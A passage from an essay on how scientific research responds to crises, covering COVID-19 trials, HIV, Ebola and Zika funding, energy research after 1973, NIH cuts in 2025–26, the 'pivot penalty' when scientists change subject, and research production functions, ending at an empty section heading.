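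Five per cent of Agarwal and Gaule's 1,433 trials is 72, about half the number their formula predicted for an ordinary disease. The comparison isn't quite fair to the COVID-19 researchers, because their trials include vaccine trials and many ordinary trials would fail the same test. But it does show that a tenfold increase in trials is a poor measure of the increase in knowledge.

The outstanding exception was RECOVERY, a trial that Oxford researchers ran in British hospitals. It began in March 2020 and compared several existing drugs with usual care. The researchers kept it simple so that busy staff could take part. A computer assigned each patient to a treatment at random, and the main outcome was survival at 28 days. In June the trial showed that hydroxychloroquine didn't help, and then that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators.

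Of about 2,100 patients who received dexamethasone, 22.9 per cent died, compared with 25.7 per cent of the 4,300 who received usual care. With 134 patients in each group, the same rates would have given roughly 31 deaths against 34, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The RECOVERY team wrote its trial protocol in only two days, but it had a lot of earlier work to draw on. *COVID-19 clinical trials*, a 2020 commentary, traces the trial to international work under the World Health Organization. That work also led to SOLIDARITY, which had recruited over 9,000 patients in 30 countries and reached the same conclusion as RECOVERY about hydroxychloroquine. *RECOVERY Trial*, Oxford's account for the national research assessment REF 2021, says that the university's experience with epidemics and with the first trials in Wuhan was essential to the design, including the choice of dexamethasone.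 Oxford had an interest in saying so, but its account fits Conant's remark about the basic knowledge at hand.

A design like RECOVERY's wasn't enough by itself. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* examined 16 trials that, like RECOVERY, tested several treatments under one plan. Only RECOVERY and one other, REMAP-CAP, performed as hoped, each with three positive and six negative results at the time. Britain had the advantage of a national health service, whose chief medical officers asked hospitals to put patients into a few large trials. Gross and Sampat say that one of the main tradeoffs in crisis research is whether to set priorities from the top or leave them to researchers. For testing existing drugs in hospitals, the evidence from COVID-19 favours setting them from the top. This is less clear for finding new ideas, since the people at the top may pick the wrong ones.

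Bad data also got published in the rush. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates, using records that a company called Surgisphere said came from 96,000 patients. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its SOLIDARITY trial. Surgisphere then refused to let independent reviewers see the records, and three of the four authors retracted the paper less than two weeks after it appeared. Hydroxychloroquine did turn out to be useless against COVID-19, but the study provided no evidence of this and interrupted a trial that could. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn papers, has listed several hundred on COVID-19. This is a small fraction of all COVID-19 papers, but it is a poor guide to their quality, because journals rarely retract a study just for being too small to be useful.

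### What happened to other research

The total number of new trials rose by 38 per cent in 2020, so COVID-19 didn't simply take trials away from other diseases. The number of new trials outside COVID-19 fell by about 10 per cent in the second and third quarters but recovered in the fourth, and was down by less than 2 per cent over the whole year, according to Agarwal and Gaule.

Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research*, are more pessimistic. They compared medical subjects closely related to COVID-19 with subjects that weren't. Papers on the related subjects became much more likely to appear in leading journals. Publications of other clinical trials fell significantly, unrelated fields lost funding, and neither trend had reversed by the end of 2020. Both studies can be right, because Riccaboni and Verginer counted published trials and the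 other study counted new ones. A registered trial may also recruit slowly or never finish, so the small fall in new trials may understate the harm.

Surveys suggest that the losses to research outside COVID-19 were considerable. In April 2020, about 4,500 researchers in the United States and Europe reported that their average working week had fallen from 61.4 hours to 54.4, according to Kellogg Insight. The fall was steepest in laboratory subjects and among parents of small children, who were disproportionately women. In a second survey, in January 2021, researchers outside COVID-related fields reported 38 per cent fewer new ideas than before the pandemic. The number of papers hadn't dropped, but this may be because people at home were writing up old data. New ideas from 2020 might have led to papers in 2023 or later, so a survey from early 2021 can't show how much research was eventually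 lost.

Closed laboratories and schools probably explain more of this than the rush to study the virus. The hours fell across most fields, including those where few researchers switched to COVID-19. A danger that left laboratories and schools open would presumably disrupt other research less, even if as many scientists switched to studying it.

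## What happens to research when a crisis drags on or fades?

How research changes after the height of an emergency depends a good deal on whether the danger goes away. HIV has been killing people for more than forty years, and research on it has continued throughout. The outbreaks of SARS, Ebola and Zika each ended within three years, and research on those diseases then declined. Energy research after the oil shock of 1973 largely followed the price of oil, growing while it was high and shrinking as it fell.

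### HIV: four decades of research

Doctors in the United States first described AIDS in mid-1981, when NIH was losing about 6 per cent of its purchasing power each year. The Institute of Medicine's *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991) describes how some NIH scientists began studying the disease anyway, with money meant for other subjects. NIH's cancer institute co-sponsored a conference on AIDS in September 1981, but it didn't invite research proposals until August 1982 or make its first awards until March 1983. Congress first gave NIH extra money for AIDS, only about $9 million, in July 1983, two years after the first reports.

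NIH was also slow because it normally waited for scientists to send in good proposals, then took nine months to decide on them. A new disease had no specialists to write proposals. Spending rose sharply only from 1986, when Congress began to set money aside for AIDS in the regular budget, and roughly doubled every year until 1988.

| Fiscal year | NIH spending on AIDS (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
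| 1983 | 21.7 |
| 1990 | 740.5 |
| 2000 | 2,004 |
| 2005 | 2,921 |
| 2008 | 2,913 |

The last three figures come from *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs* (2008), by the Congressional Research Service. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation, so the level budget after 2005 bought less research each year.

Early AIDS funding didn't produce very good research. Critics complained that NIH was funding weak proposals, and the Institute of Medicine agreed that strong ones were scarce. Reviewers' scores for AIDS proposals caught up with those in other fields only around 1988. Between 1987 and 1988, the number of proposals that scientists submitted on their own initiative to the NIH institute handling most AIDS research rose from 150 to more than 400. It took about seven years for AIDS to become an ordinary field, with plenty of researchers who had good ideas of their own.

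Activists probably had more influence on how NIH and the regulators worked than on the first big rise in funding. The best-known group, ACT UP, began in March 1987, when spending was already growing fast, although gay organisations had been lobbying for years. Its members taught themselves the science and protested at the drug regulator in 1988 and at NIH in 1990. They won seats on the committees that planned NIH's trials, and they helped patients who couldn't join a trial get experimental drugs. They also pushed the regulator to approve drugs on early signs of benefit, such as laboratory measurements. The drawback was that doctors could end up prescribing a drug without knowing whether it kept people alive. By 1994 some of the same activists were asking for larger trials before approval.

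French scientists isolated HIV in 1983, and American scientists showed in 1984 that it caused AIDS. They could work this fast because the American "War on Cancer" of the 1970s had paid for research on retroviruses, the family HIV belongs to. The first drug, AZT, also came out of cancer research. Regulators approved it in 1987, but the virus soon became resistant to it. In 1996 doctors began to give patients three drugs at once, including a new type called a protease inhibitor. The virus can't easily become resistant to all three at once, and the American death rate from AIDS fell by almost half within a year.

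It took fifteen years to get from the first reports to a treatment that kept working. Much of the work had to be done in order. Scientists had to find the virus, identify the enzymes it needs, make compounds that block them and then test the compounds in patients. More money in 1982 might have helped mainly by starting this work sooner.

Drugs can also prevent infection. American regulators approved a daily pill for this in 2012. In 2021 they approved an injection given every two months, and in June 2025 they approved lenacapavir, which is injected only twice a year. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who received the daily pill.

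There is still no HIV vaccine. The best result came from a trial in Thailand in 2009, where a vaccine reduced infections by 31 per cent. A modified version failed in South Africa in 2020, and researchers stopped another large trial in 2023 because its vaccine wasn't working. Lack of money may have slowed vaccine research at first, since in 1990 NIH spent $83.9 million on vaccines and $305.8 million on treatments. But funders later spent several hundred million dollars a year on HIV vaccines, and the main obstacles are biological.

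Most people recover from COVID-19, so vaccine developers could try to imitate the immune response of those who did. Almost nobody clears HIV without treatment, so HIV researchers have no such response to imitate. The virus also mutates so quickly that a single patient carries many versions of it, and sugar molecules hide much of its surface from antibodies. Some patients eventually make antibodies that block many strains, but usually only after years of infection, and no one has yet found a reliable way to induce them with a vaccine. Many vaccines are useful because they make an infection milder, but HIV inserts its genes into long-lived cells within days, so a vaccine against it has to stop nearly every infection at the start.

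Decades of funding therefore produced excellent drugs for the virus but no vaccine. The money kept skilled people in the field, ready to use new discoveries, but it was a poor predictor of when those discoveries would come.

Few other diseases have had such support. Head, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries*, added up research awards by public and charitable funders from 2000 to 2017. HIV received $42.1 billion, or 40 per cent of the total for infectious diseases. That was $772 for each year of healthy life lost to HIV worldwide in 2017, against $156 for tuberculosis and $33 for pneumonia. The comparison makes HIV look somewhat more favoured than it was, because treatments developed through research had reduced the harm from HIV by 2017, which raised the spending per year of life lost.

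### SARS, Ebola and Zika: research that came and went

Most of the money for these three diseases came after people had started dying. The table shows yearly averages calculated from figures from Head and colleagues.

| Virus | Awards in quieter years | Awards after an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Coronaviruses | about $16 million a year (2000–17, without 2004 and 2015) | $149.5 million in 2004, $87.7 million in 2015 |
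| Ebola | under $30 million a year (2000–13) | about $200 million a year (2014–17) |
| Zika | under $1 million a year (2000–15) | about $150 million a year (2016–17) |

The first peak for coronaviruses followed SARS, and the second followed MERS, a related disease that appeared in the Middle East in 2012. Ebola had more research money than Zika before its big outbreak, partly because the United States feared that someone might use the virus as a weapon. Fitchett, Lichtman and colleagues (2016), in *Ebola research funding*, counted $1.035 billion for Ebola and the related Marburg virus between 1997 and April 2015. Funders awarded 42 per cent of it in the last sixteen months of that period.

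Papers followed the same pattern with a delay. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies*, found that papers on SARS peaked at 716 in 2004, after the outbreak ended, and then declined for fifteen years. Before 2014, researchers typically published 43 papers a year on Ebola, according to *Bibliometric Indicators of the Zika Outbreak*. Ballabeni and Boggio (2015), in *Publications in PubMed on Ebola and the 2014 outbreak*, found more than 888 in 2014, about 13 times as many as the year before. Other counts for 2014 are closer to 600. One database had only 44 papers on Zika from 1952 to 2013. Zhang and colleagues found over 5,400 by the end of 2019, and the number per year peaked in 2018, two years after the emergency.

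Some of this decline was sensible. Nobody has reported a case of SARS since 2004, and a scientist who moved on to a disease that was still killing people may well have done more good. But related viruses were still circulating in animals, and some of what scientists had learned about SARS and MERS later helped them develop COVID-19 vaccines.

Research can also progress while the number of papers falls. The number of papers on Ebola kept falling through the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,200 people. Yet a trial during that outbreak identified the first two treatments that clearly reduced deaths from Ebola.

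Fading interest did the most damage to vaccines that still needed testing in people. At least two SARS vaccines reached small safety trials and went no further. The drug company Sanofi gave up its Zika vaccine in 2017, after the American government cut its support, and there is still no licensed vaccine against Zika. Vaccine trials also need infections, so once an outbreak ends, even a well-funded trial may have to wait for the next one.

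Ebola research turned out better, because a vaccine was ready for testing while people were still catching the disease. Canadian scientists had made one in the early 2000s and shown that it protected monkeys. Development then made little progress for about ten years. In 2015 researchers tested the vaccine in Guinea, towards the end of the outbreak, and it worked very well. American regulators approved it in 2019. If the safety trials had taken place in 2010, the vaccine could have been available when the outbreak began.

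The rise and fall also affects who does the research. Kagan, Moran-Gilad and Fire (2020), in *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*, looked at nearly two decades of papers. SARS and MERS together accounted for 0.4 per cent of virology papers, and HIV for 7.9 per cent. The typical author on SARS had published their first paper only four years earlier, compared with seven years for HIV. Among people who wrote more than one paper on a disease, SARS researchers averaged 3.84 papers on it and HIV researchers averaged 6.31. Part of that gap arises because a disease that persists gives people longer to write about it, and MERS researchers were as experienced as HIV researchers. Still, the figures suggest that many scientists worked on SARS only briefly.

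In May 2026 the World Health Organization declared an emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Ebola virus. By June there were more than 1,000 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but *Mapping the global evidence base of bundibugyo ebolavirus disease* (Boatemaa, Osei and Forkuo, 2026) found no licensed vaccine, specific treatment or validated rapid test for it. The two licensed Ebola vaccines target a different species of the virus.

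Scientists had already made a vaccine against Bundibugyo that protected monkeys, but nobody had taken it to approval. The virus had caused only two known outbreaks, with fewer than 200 cases between them, so a funder choosing between Bundibugyo and malaria would have had a strong case for choosing malaria. But finishing the safety trials in people would have cost little compared with the emergency and would have left less to do in 2026.

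### Energy research after 1973

Oil cost about $3 a barrel before October 1973, when Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States. A few months later it cost nearly $12. American government spending on energy research then rose severalfold, to a peak around 1980. By the late 1980s this spending had fallen by more than half in real terms.

The price of oil explains much, but not all, of this. President Reagan's government began cutting funding in 1981, when oil was still close to its highest price, because it thought companies should develop new energy technology themselves. Prices slid over the next few years and collapsed in 1986, which removed most of the pressure to restore the money. The government cut solar research heavily and closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had set up in 1980 to help companies make fuel from coal and shale. Closing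 it was probably right, since the fuel would have cost far more than oil. The cuts to solar research look worse today, although research continued elsewhere, notably in Japan.

Companies and inventors also responded to the price. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American energy patents from 1970 to 1994 to separate two reasons why people invent more. A higher price makes an invention worth more, and better existing knowledge makes it easier to invent something. He measured the usefulness of existing knowledge by how often later patents cited earlier ones. Price and existing knowledge both had a strong effect, and leaving out knowledge made the response to prices look smaller than it was.

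His long-run elasticity was about 0.35, so if energy prices double and stay there, inventors eventually produce about 27 per cent more energy patents. More than half of the increase comes within five years. The elasticity is close to the 0.43 that Agarwal and Gaule found between the market for a disease's treatments and the number of drug trials. In both cases research increases by much less than the need does.

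The response is limited partly because people can't easily change what they work on. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, found that very few inventors hold patents on both clean and dirty ways of producing electricity. They estimated that raising the price of natural gas enough to cover the damage from its carbon emissions would increase clean patents by about a third in the medium run.

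The knowledge inventors gain while prices are high remains after prices fall. In an earlier study of 13 industries that use a lot of energy, Popp (1998) estimated that the median new patent eventually saved nearly $9 million worth of energy. When he simulated a 10 per cent energy tax, firms at first saved energy mainly by replacing it with other inputs, but in the long run new inventions saved much more, because each one added to those before it. A short burst of research can therefore bring benefits for decades, as some of the wartime medical research did.

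Prices are still a poor guide to dangers that haven't arrived. The oil price reflected how scarce oil was at the time. It didn't reflect climate change, and cheap oil in the late 1980s discouraged research just as scientists were becoming more worried about warming. Most emerging risks have no price at all. In 2019, no price was higher because a pandemic might start the following year, so funders had to decide whether to pay for pandemic research without that signal.

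### Research capacity in 2025 and 2026

Since COVID-19, funders have put more money into preparing for the next epidemic, but most of the total has gone to research on coronaviruses. In *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens*, Furst, Antonio and colleagues (2026) tracked awards worth at least $25.9 billion between 2020 and December 2025. Up to 80 per cent of this went to coronaviruses, while all the other pathogens they tracked received between $5 billion and $7 billion combined. Hantaviruses, a rare strain of which caused an outbreak in 2026, received at most $59 million.

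The one real change from the years after SARS was that funders gave between $1.1 billion and $1.8 billion to work on pathogens that nobody has identified yet, for example to build research networks that can start quickly. These totals are incomplete because about a quarter of the awards had no published amount.

NIH provided nearly half of the $25.9 billion, so its cuts affect the whole field. In 2025 it decided not to renew its two main university programmes on HIV vaccine design. That August, the American health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although the first two COVID-19 vaccines in the United States used this technology.

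NIH has lost staff too. Ginexi (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Elizabeth Ginexi, Ph.D*, told a congressional task force in June that 1,112 people with PhDs had left the agency, more than any other agency had lost. She managed grants at NIH for 22 years, until April 2025, and was asking Congress to block a proposed rule that would let political appointees cancel grants at any time. She also said that research agencies across the government lost 11 scientists with PhDs for every one they hired, a net loss of more than 4,000. Her staff figures come from an analysis in the journal *Science*, whose headline puts the loss for the whole government at more than 10,000. Her testimony doesn't give the number of people with PhDs NIH had before, so it is hard to judge how severe the loss was.

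Her grant figures need more caution. She says NIH had ended or suspended at least 5,468 grants by April 2026, but the article she cites dates from January. The number also seems to include grants that courts ordered NIH to restore. She puts the money still lost at over $450 million, which is about 1 per cent of NIH's yearly budget, though the cuts fell most heavily on infectious diseases, vaccines and health disparities. Her historical account is also one-sided. She credits NIH-funded researchers with developing AZT and running trials that no private company would take on, but a company, Burroughs Wellcome, sponsored the trial that led to AZT's approval.

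She also warned that lost expertise doesn't return when funding is restored. The early years of AIDS research support this, since good proposals lagged about two years behind the money, even though NIH could draw on experienced retrovirus researchers.

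## What does it cost scientists to change subject?

A field that has lost its experienced researchers, or is too new to have any, has to recruit from other subjects. Scientists may do weaker work after they switch, and they may not want to switch. Hill and colleagues measured how much weaker the work is, and the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction.

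### Measuring the size of a pivot

Hill and colleagues judge how far researchers have moved by the journals they cite. They count how often a new paper cites each journal, then do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years. The pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts:

$$\text{pivot size} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

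Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of past counts and $\mathbf{b}$ is the list for the new paper. The top of the fraction is the product of the two counts for each journal, summed over all journals. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the mix of journals, not on the number of references.

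Suppose a scientist's recent papers cited a virology journal 30 times, an immunology journal 40 times and an economics journal never. Written as a vector, these counts are (30, 40, 0), which has length √(30² + 40² + 0²) = 50. The table shows three papers the scientist might write next.

| Next paper | Virology citations | Immunology citations | Economics citations | Cosine similarity | Pivot size |
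|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same | 15 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Economics of vaccination | 0 | 12 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Pure economics | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

For the paper on vaccination, the top of the fraction is 40 × 12 = 480 and the bottom is 50 × 20 = 1,000.

Journals are an imperfect guide to subjects. For example, a virologist who starts citing a different virology journal will appear to have changed subject. An anonymous review, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), questioned the use of journals rather than fields. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 broad fields instead of some 40,000 journals. Pivots then looked smaller, with only 5 per cent of papers having a pivot above 0.5, but papers with larger pivots still tended to have lower impact.

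### How much does impact fall?

Hill and colleagues call a paper high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. In a sample of 25.8 million papers, 7.4 per cent of those with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest.

The penalty extends beyond the most successful papers. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30 per cent more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest about 55 per cent fewer. Large pivots are also harder to publish. Among 1.07 million preprints (papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them), nearly all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest did. The high-impact rate of 2.2 per cent for the largest pivots covers only published work. If two-thirds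 of such work were published in research generally, the rate including unpublished work would be about 1.5 per cent.

People who make large pivots may differ from those who don't, for instance because their earlier work was going badly, so changing subject may not explain the whole gap between 7.4 and 2.2 per cent in the chance of writing an important paper. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's large pivots with the same researcher's small ones, the gap was much smaller, though it didn't disappear. This comparison is the better guide to what one person loses by moving. The full gap is still useful to a funder choosing between a specialist and a newcomer, because differences between the people also affect the work it funds.

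The comparison within one career can't show that changing subject causes weaker papers either, because people choose when to move. A researcher may try a new subject just after running out of good ideas, and the next paper might have been poor in any subject.

Hill and colleagues also studied 1.8 million American patents, measuring an inventor's pivot by the technology classes of the patents cited instead of by journals. They again found that impact falls as the pivot grows. The relationship has become steeper in both science and patenting over the past five decades. One plausible reason is that newcomers to a subject now have more to learn. If so, the physicists who moved to radar in 1940 may have had an easier time than their successors would today, although the data don't go back that far.

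Earlier research found that successful papers usually build mostly on familiar knowledge and add a few unusual combinations. Papers with large pivots contain many unusual combinations but little familiar knowledge, which may partly explain why they are weaker. Outsiders do bring a fresh perspective, but they may not know which parts of the subject others already rely on. The penalty remained when Hill and colleagues allowed for both the familiar knowledge and the unusual combinations, so this can't be the full explanation.

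### What happens when events force scientists to move?

To avoid the problem of scientists choosing when to move, Hill and colleagues studied retractions, which can push scientists out of a subject. When a journal withdraws a paper, other scientists who were building on it may have to find something else to work on, even though they did nothing wrong.

The study started with 13,455 retracted papers and followed 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction but hadn't written it. It looked separately at the 18,505 who had cited one at least twice, since they probably relied on it more. The comparison group was 162,793 researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had published at a similar rate. If both groups were changing in the same way before the retraction, any difference that appears afterwards is probably due to the retraction. After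 the retraction, the affected researchers moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group did, and the impact of their papers fell.

This is better evidence that pivoting causes the fall in impact, but some of that fall may come from the retraction itself. A retraction can waste years of work, or put other scientists off the whole subject and so reduce citations to anyone who stays in it. Scientists pushed out of a declining subject may also do worse than those who move to one that excites them.

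The pandemic pulled researchers towards a new subject. It affected all of science at once, so there was no unaffected group of scientists to use as a comparison, as there was in the retraction study. Hill and colleagues instead took 6,406 scientists who had first published in 2005 and who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020, and matched each with one who hadn't written about it but had started in the same year, worked in the same field and published about as much. They also compared COVID-19 papers with other papers that the same person published in 2020.

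Papers from 2020 had had little time to collect citations, so the study rated them by the journal they appeared in. A journal scored highly if a large share of its papers from 2000 to 2019 had reached the top 5 per cent for citations. Among papers with the same pivot size, those on COVID-19 appeared in higher-scoring journals than those on other subjects. But scientists writing about COVID-19 had also moved much further from their earlier work, and papers with larger pivots tended to appear in lower-scoring journals. This cancelled most of the advantage of writing about the pandemic.

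The penalty persisted in large teams, among authors with new collaborators, and in work that had a grant. Hill and colleagues concluded that the penalty is a basic limit on how well science can adapt. I find the pandemic evidence less convincing than the retraction study, because editors in 2020 were eager for papers on the virus and may have accepted weak ones, and much of the work was hurried. But hurry during the pandemic can't explain the penalty in earlier decades, and the two tests have different weaknesses.

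### How much money does it take to change a scientist's direction?

Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists think up themselves. Sometimes the agency issues a call for proposals on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2–3 million for it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to find out how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction.

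He needed to know how close each call was to each scientist's earlier work. For this he used the method by which PubMed, the main index of medical papers, suggests related articles. Leaving out some details, the similarity of documents $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j \frac{\lambda_{j,a}\,\lambda_{j,b}}{f_j}$$

where $\lambda_{j,a}$ is larger the more often document $a$ mentions topic $j$, and $f_j$ is how common the topic is among all documents. Two documents that both keep mentioning Zika therefore score much higher than two that both keep mentioning patients.

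There were roughly 140,000 possible applicants, and on average a call attracted between five and six of every 10,000. Myers compared the effects of how much money a call offered and how similar it was to scientists' earlier work, using standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies. In one version of the calculation, a call with one standard deviation more money attracted about 4 more applicants per 10,000 scientists, while a call that was one standard deviation more similar attracted about 17 more. The response was also concentrated among the nearest specialists. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) puts the effect of being in the closest 1 per cent at roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

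Dividing one effect by the other shows how much more grant money it would take for a scientist to change direction. Myers's published appendix gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. An easy next project would be to test a dengue vaccine on monkeys. An average next project, one standard deviation further away, would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Although the two projects look almost the same to an outsider, the virologist would need about four times as much expected grant money (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to be as willing to take the second as the first.

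Even a small change of subject is expensive because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000, scientists' knowledge is specialised, and many scientists like what they already do. The estimate may be too high for other settings, because NIH staff often use these calls to fill gaps in subjects that scientists have neglected, and some of the extra money may be compensation for a dull topic. The estimate also comes from ordinary times. In 2020 many scientists began work on COVID-19 before any grant arrived, so in an emergency the wish to help can replace a good deal of money, though it can't give scientists expertise they lack.

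NIH's targeted grants were between 8 and 22 per cent larger than ordinary ones, depending on the comparison, rather than four times as large, so they probably went mainly to scientists whose work was already close to the topic.

Even so, targeted grants may be worth their extra cost. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) measures their effect by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. In the published article, Myers concludes that these grants may more than make up for their higher cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

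In one comparison, winning a targeted grant raised the average standing of the journals a scientist later published in by 16 per cent, against 8 per cent for an ordinary grant, but the gap could easily be due to chance. When Myers allowed for differences between applicants and projects, both figures were about 7 per cent. That fits his explanation, under which any advantage would come from who applies and not from the type of grant.

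His result is consistent with the pivot penalty. A funding call can be good value for the funder if it attracts good people from neighbouring subjects, but it would probably get weaker work from people in distant ones.

### Is a weaker paper on a new danger still worth writing?

The most cited papers aren't always the ones that help the public most. A study that helps hospitals understand how a new virus spreads may get fewer citations than a paper on a fashionable protein and still save more lives. Hill and colleagues also have some evidence from patents and share prices. Patents are less likely to cite papers with large pivots, and a listed company's share price rises less when it receives a patent with a large pivot. Both measures concern commercial value, though, so they wouldn't capture a study that led a city to close a contaminated well.

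The penalty is therefore better treated as a reduction in what redirected effort produces than as a reason not to redirect it. In the first section's example, 25 researchers from other subjects supplied 100 researcher-years. If they publish as many papers as specialists do, and the raw figures of 2.2 and 7.4 per cent apply, they produce as many high-impact papers as specialists would in about 30 researcher-years. Moving them would still be worthwhile if a high-impact paper on the danger were worth more than about 3.4 times as much as one on their old subject. That condition seems easy to meet for a serious danger that almost nobody has studied. The true penalty is probably smaller, since the raw figures partly reflect differences between people and apply to the largest possible kind of move.

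The discount may also shrink with time. Pivot size depends on the last three years of work, so each paper in a new subject makes the next one look more familiar. Suppose the scientist in the earlier table switches to pure economics and keeps writing papers that each cite the economics journal 25 times. If all of this happens within three years, the pivot sizes are:

| Paper in the new subject | Pivot size |
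|---|---|
| First | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.11 |

By the fifth paper, the scientist's pivot score is almost as low as a lifelong specialist's. The score falls automatically, whether or not the scientist has learned any economics. The high success rate of papers with small pivots averages lifelong specialists together with recent arrivals, so it doesn't show how well recent arrivals do.

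Some evidence suggests that changing direction can benefit scientists over a longer period. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning researchers as deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, took over their field after 2013. Those who stuck to their earlier directions published more, but their work had less impact, and this disadvantage grew gradually over the decade. The anonymous reviewer had similarly complained that the pivot study gave too little attention to the benefits of pivoting and to when they arrive. But machine learning was an unusual case. Unlike a chemist who moves to earthquake research, these researchers could change methods without leaving their field, and the new direction was attracting enormous attention.

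According to *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, doctoral students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate than those who had not, and no more likely to produce exceptional work later.

### Training people before a crisis

A researcher who changes subject during a pandemic writes their weaker first papers in the new field when doctors most need good answers. If they move five years earlier, they can write those papers when little depends on them. This is the best argument for having some researchers study a danger before it becomes a crisis.

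The scientists needn't all work on the new subject full time. In the example above, one earlier paper in the new subject nearly halved the pivot size of the next. The score may exaggerate how much anyone learns from one paper, but a small project also gives a scientist a few collaborators and some idea of what the specialists already know. A funder could pay an immunologist to spend a day a week on a neglected virus, which would take only a fifth of a researcher-year each year from their main subject.

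Such support would have to continue, because Myers found that the effects of a targeted grant on what scientists study and how much they publish fade after four to five years. A single grant in 2027 would therefore do little to prepare for a crisis in 2035. He also observed that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change their laboratories' focus. Scientists have to produce results from the start, which favours people who already know the subject. A grant that covered a year of retraining would be a sensible experiment, and funders could compare its winners with applicants who narrowly missed out.

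Funders could also train students, though those who change discipline may need help to get onto a doctoral programme. A referee who had published in the target discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of their disadvantage at admission. The result was only suggestive, and such referees may simply pick good students. If the effect is real, one established researcher with contacts in both subjects could help several students make the change.

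The main difficulty is guessing which danger to prepare for. A country that trains 50 people for an outbreak that never comes loses some of the other work they could have done. It can reduce that risk by choosing skills useful in several crises, such as designing clinical trials, or by supporting research on a whole family of viruses, as the United States did with retroviruses before AIDS.

When a crisis begins, some scientists will still have to come from distant subjects. The penalty is a reason to give them work that uses what they already know. For example, an engineer who understands airflow can study hospital ventilation without first becoming a virologist.

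## Do more people and money bring proportionally more results?

The pivot penalty makes a newcomer's work weaker than a specialist's. Even if newcomers were just as good, doubling the number of researchers in a field probably wouldn't double what they discover, because some of them would repeat each other's work. Doubling the budget would achieve even less, because part of the money would go to higher pay.

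### The research production function

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 in his work on economic growth. One common form is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

The left-hand side is how much knowledge a field adds in a year. $R$ is the number of researchers, $A$ is the knowledge the field already has, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale.

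The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) reflects the loss from duplication. When it is 1, there is no loss, and twice as many researchers produce twice as much. When it is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 41 per cent more. The exponent $\phi$ (phi) measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. It is positive if existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, as a better microscope does, and negative if earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. When it is 0, the two effects cancel out.

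Suppose $\delta$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\phi$ is 0. Then 100 researchers produce √100 = 10 units of knowledge a year, or 40 units in four years. If 400 researchers work for one year instead, they produce √400 = 20 units. Both teams put in 400 researcher-years, but the larger team produces half as much. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

| λ | Units from 100 researchers in four years | Units from 400 researchers in one year | Researchers needed to match the four-year total in one year |
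|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 126 | 89 | 635 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 3.3 | 102,400 |

The last column is the same for any value of $\phi$. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve an equivalent form of the equation. In the notation used here, their solution for a period of $T$ years is

$$\frac{A(T)^{1-\phi} - A(0)^{1-\phi}}{1-\phi} = \delta \int_0^T R^{\lambda}\,dt$$

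when $\phi$ isn't 1. The number of researchers appears only on the right, so two teams that start with the same knowledge and have the same total of $R^\lambda$ over time end with the same knowledge.

The equation sets no minimum time, so it implies that enough researchers could finish any project in an afternoon. Speeding up work that must be done in sequence therefore takes more resources than the table suggests.

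### How large are λ and φ?

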